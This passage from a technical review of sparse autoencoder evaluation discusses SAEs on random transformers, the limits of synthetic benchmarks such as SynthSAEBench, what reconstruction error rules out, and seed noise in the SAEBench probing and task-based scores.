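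An SAE on a random transformer may therefore have found real features of the activations. Its good score misleads only readers who take it as evidence of what the model learned in training. Latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. SAEs may find something extra in trained models, and Heap and colleagues claim only that the average scores fail to show it.

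The total score also makes it harder to compare trained and untrained models. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 dominated the middle layers of trained Pythia-160M but not those of untrained copies. Where that holds, equal variance explained means the SAE reconstructs much less of the trained model's content than of the untrained model's. Comparing content FVU would be fairer.

### How far synthetic results carry over

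Korznikov and colleagues' features occur independently, and those in *Sparse but Wrong* are perpendicular in most of the experiments. Real features are probably neither independent nor perpendicular. In the SynthSAEBench paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 16,384 overlapping features, many arranged in hierarchies, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what number of features or strength of correlation would be realistic. Some concepts may not correspond to single directions.

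Korznikov and colleagues argue that synthetic data are still a useful minimum test, because an SAE that fails when features really are sparse and linear is unlikely to work on a language model. This is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but it doesn't show that the numbers carry over to real models. TopK's advantage in their synthetic test disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions matched the fully trained SAE about as closely as those of the other types did. Likewise, the 9% recovery rate isn't a precise estimate for Gemma or Llama.

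Synthetic tests also give conflicting results on whether SAEs with lower error recover the true features better. Korznikov and colleagues scored eight SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Variance explained ranged from 77% to 95%, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, and the SAEs ranked almost identically on the two measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an SAE that chooses its latents by matching pursuit, and it explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, this SAE explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Matching pursuit was apparently using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

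### What a high error rules out

Low reconstruction error isn't sufficient to show that a dictionary's features are correct, and *Sparse but Wrong* shows that it isn't always necessary either. At an L0 of five, the true dictionary had nearly 80% more error than the trained one, even though its directions were correct, because it needed more of them active at once.

A high error therefore shows that the reconstruction misses part of the activation, but the dictionary's directions may still be sound. An evaluator can test them by allowing more active latents and searching for the best values, as in inference-time optimisation. If the error stays high, the dictionary lacks directions needed to reconstruct the activation. If the error falls, the evaluator should check that a random dictionary of the same size doesn't improve as much, because almost any large dictionary reconstructs well with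 enough active latents.

### Noise in the alternative benchmarks

If error can't identify the right features, an alternative is to test the latents on tasks. Probing has revealed differences that were missing from variance explained or reversed in it, as with whitening and the cosine encoder. But Chanin audited six of the task-based evaluations in SAEBench and found problems with all of them.

He first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. For probing with a single latent, one run of each SAE can reliably separate two SAEs only if their scores differ by at least 3.5 percentage points. In a newer version, which replaces the five original datasets with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, a difference of 0.4 points is enough. The gains from whitening and the cosine encoder exceed both thresholds.

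Chanin then trained four similar SAE variants three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For nine others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. None of the task-based scores separated SAEs as clearly as MSE did. MSE is therefore a precise measurement, but *Sparse but Wrong* shows that it can measure the wrong quantity.

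On synthetic data, Chanin could compare the scores with the true features. Probing tracked recovery of those features reasonably well, but probes using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate on single features for almost every SAE, even though recovery varied widely. Two other evaluations failed, and Chanin recommends using neither. The first tests whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier, and it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The second tests whether deleting latents damages the classifier for one concept more than those for related concepts, and at the standard setting its scores had about zero correlation with recovery.

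Some task-based scores also miss faults that reconstruction error would reveal immediately. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, giving each latent the wrong direction, probing accuracy and the AI judge's scores changed by no more than the noise. Both depend only on when latents are active, not on what they add to the reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming an SAE has learned meaningful features train the partly random baselines on the same data and compare them with the SAE on every score used to support the claim, preferably with several seeds. Repeating the comparison at several values of L0 would also help show whether a low error comes from mixing features together.
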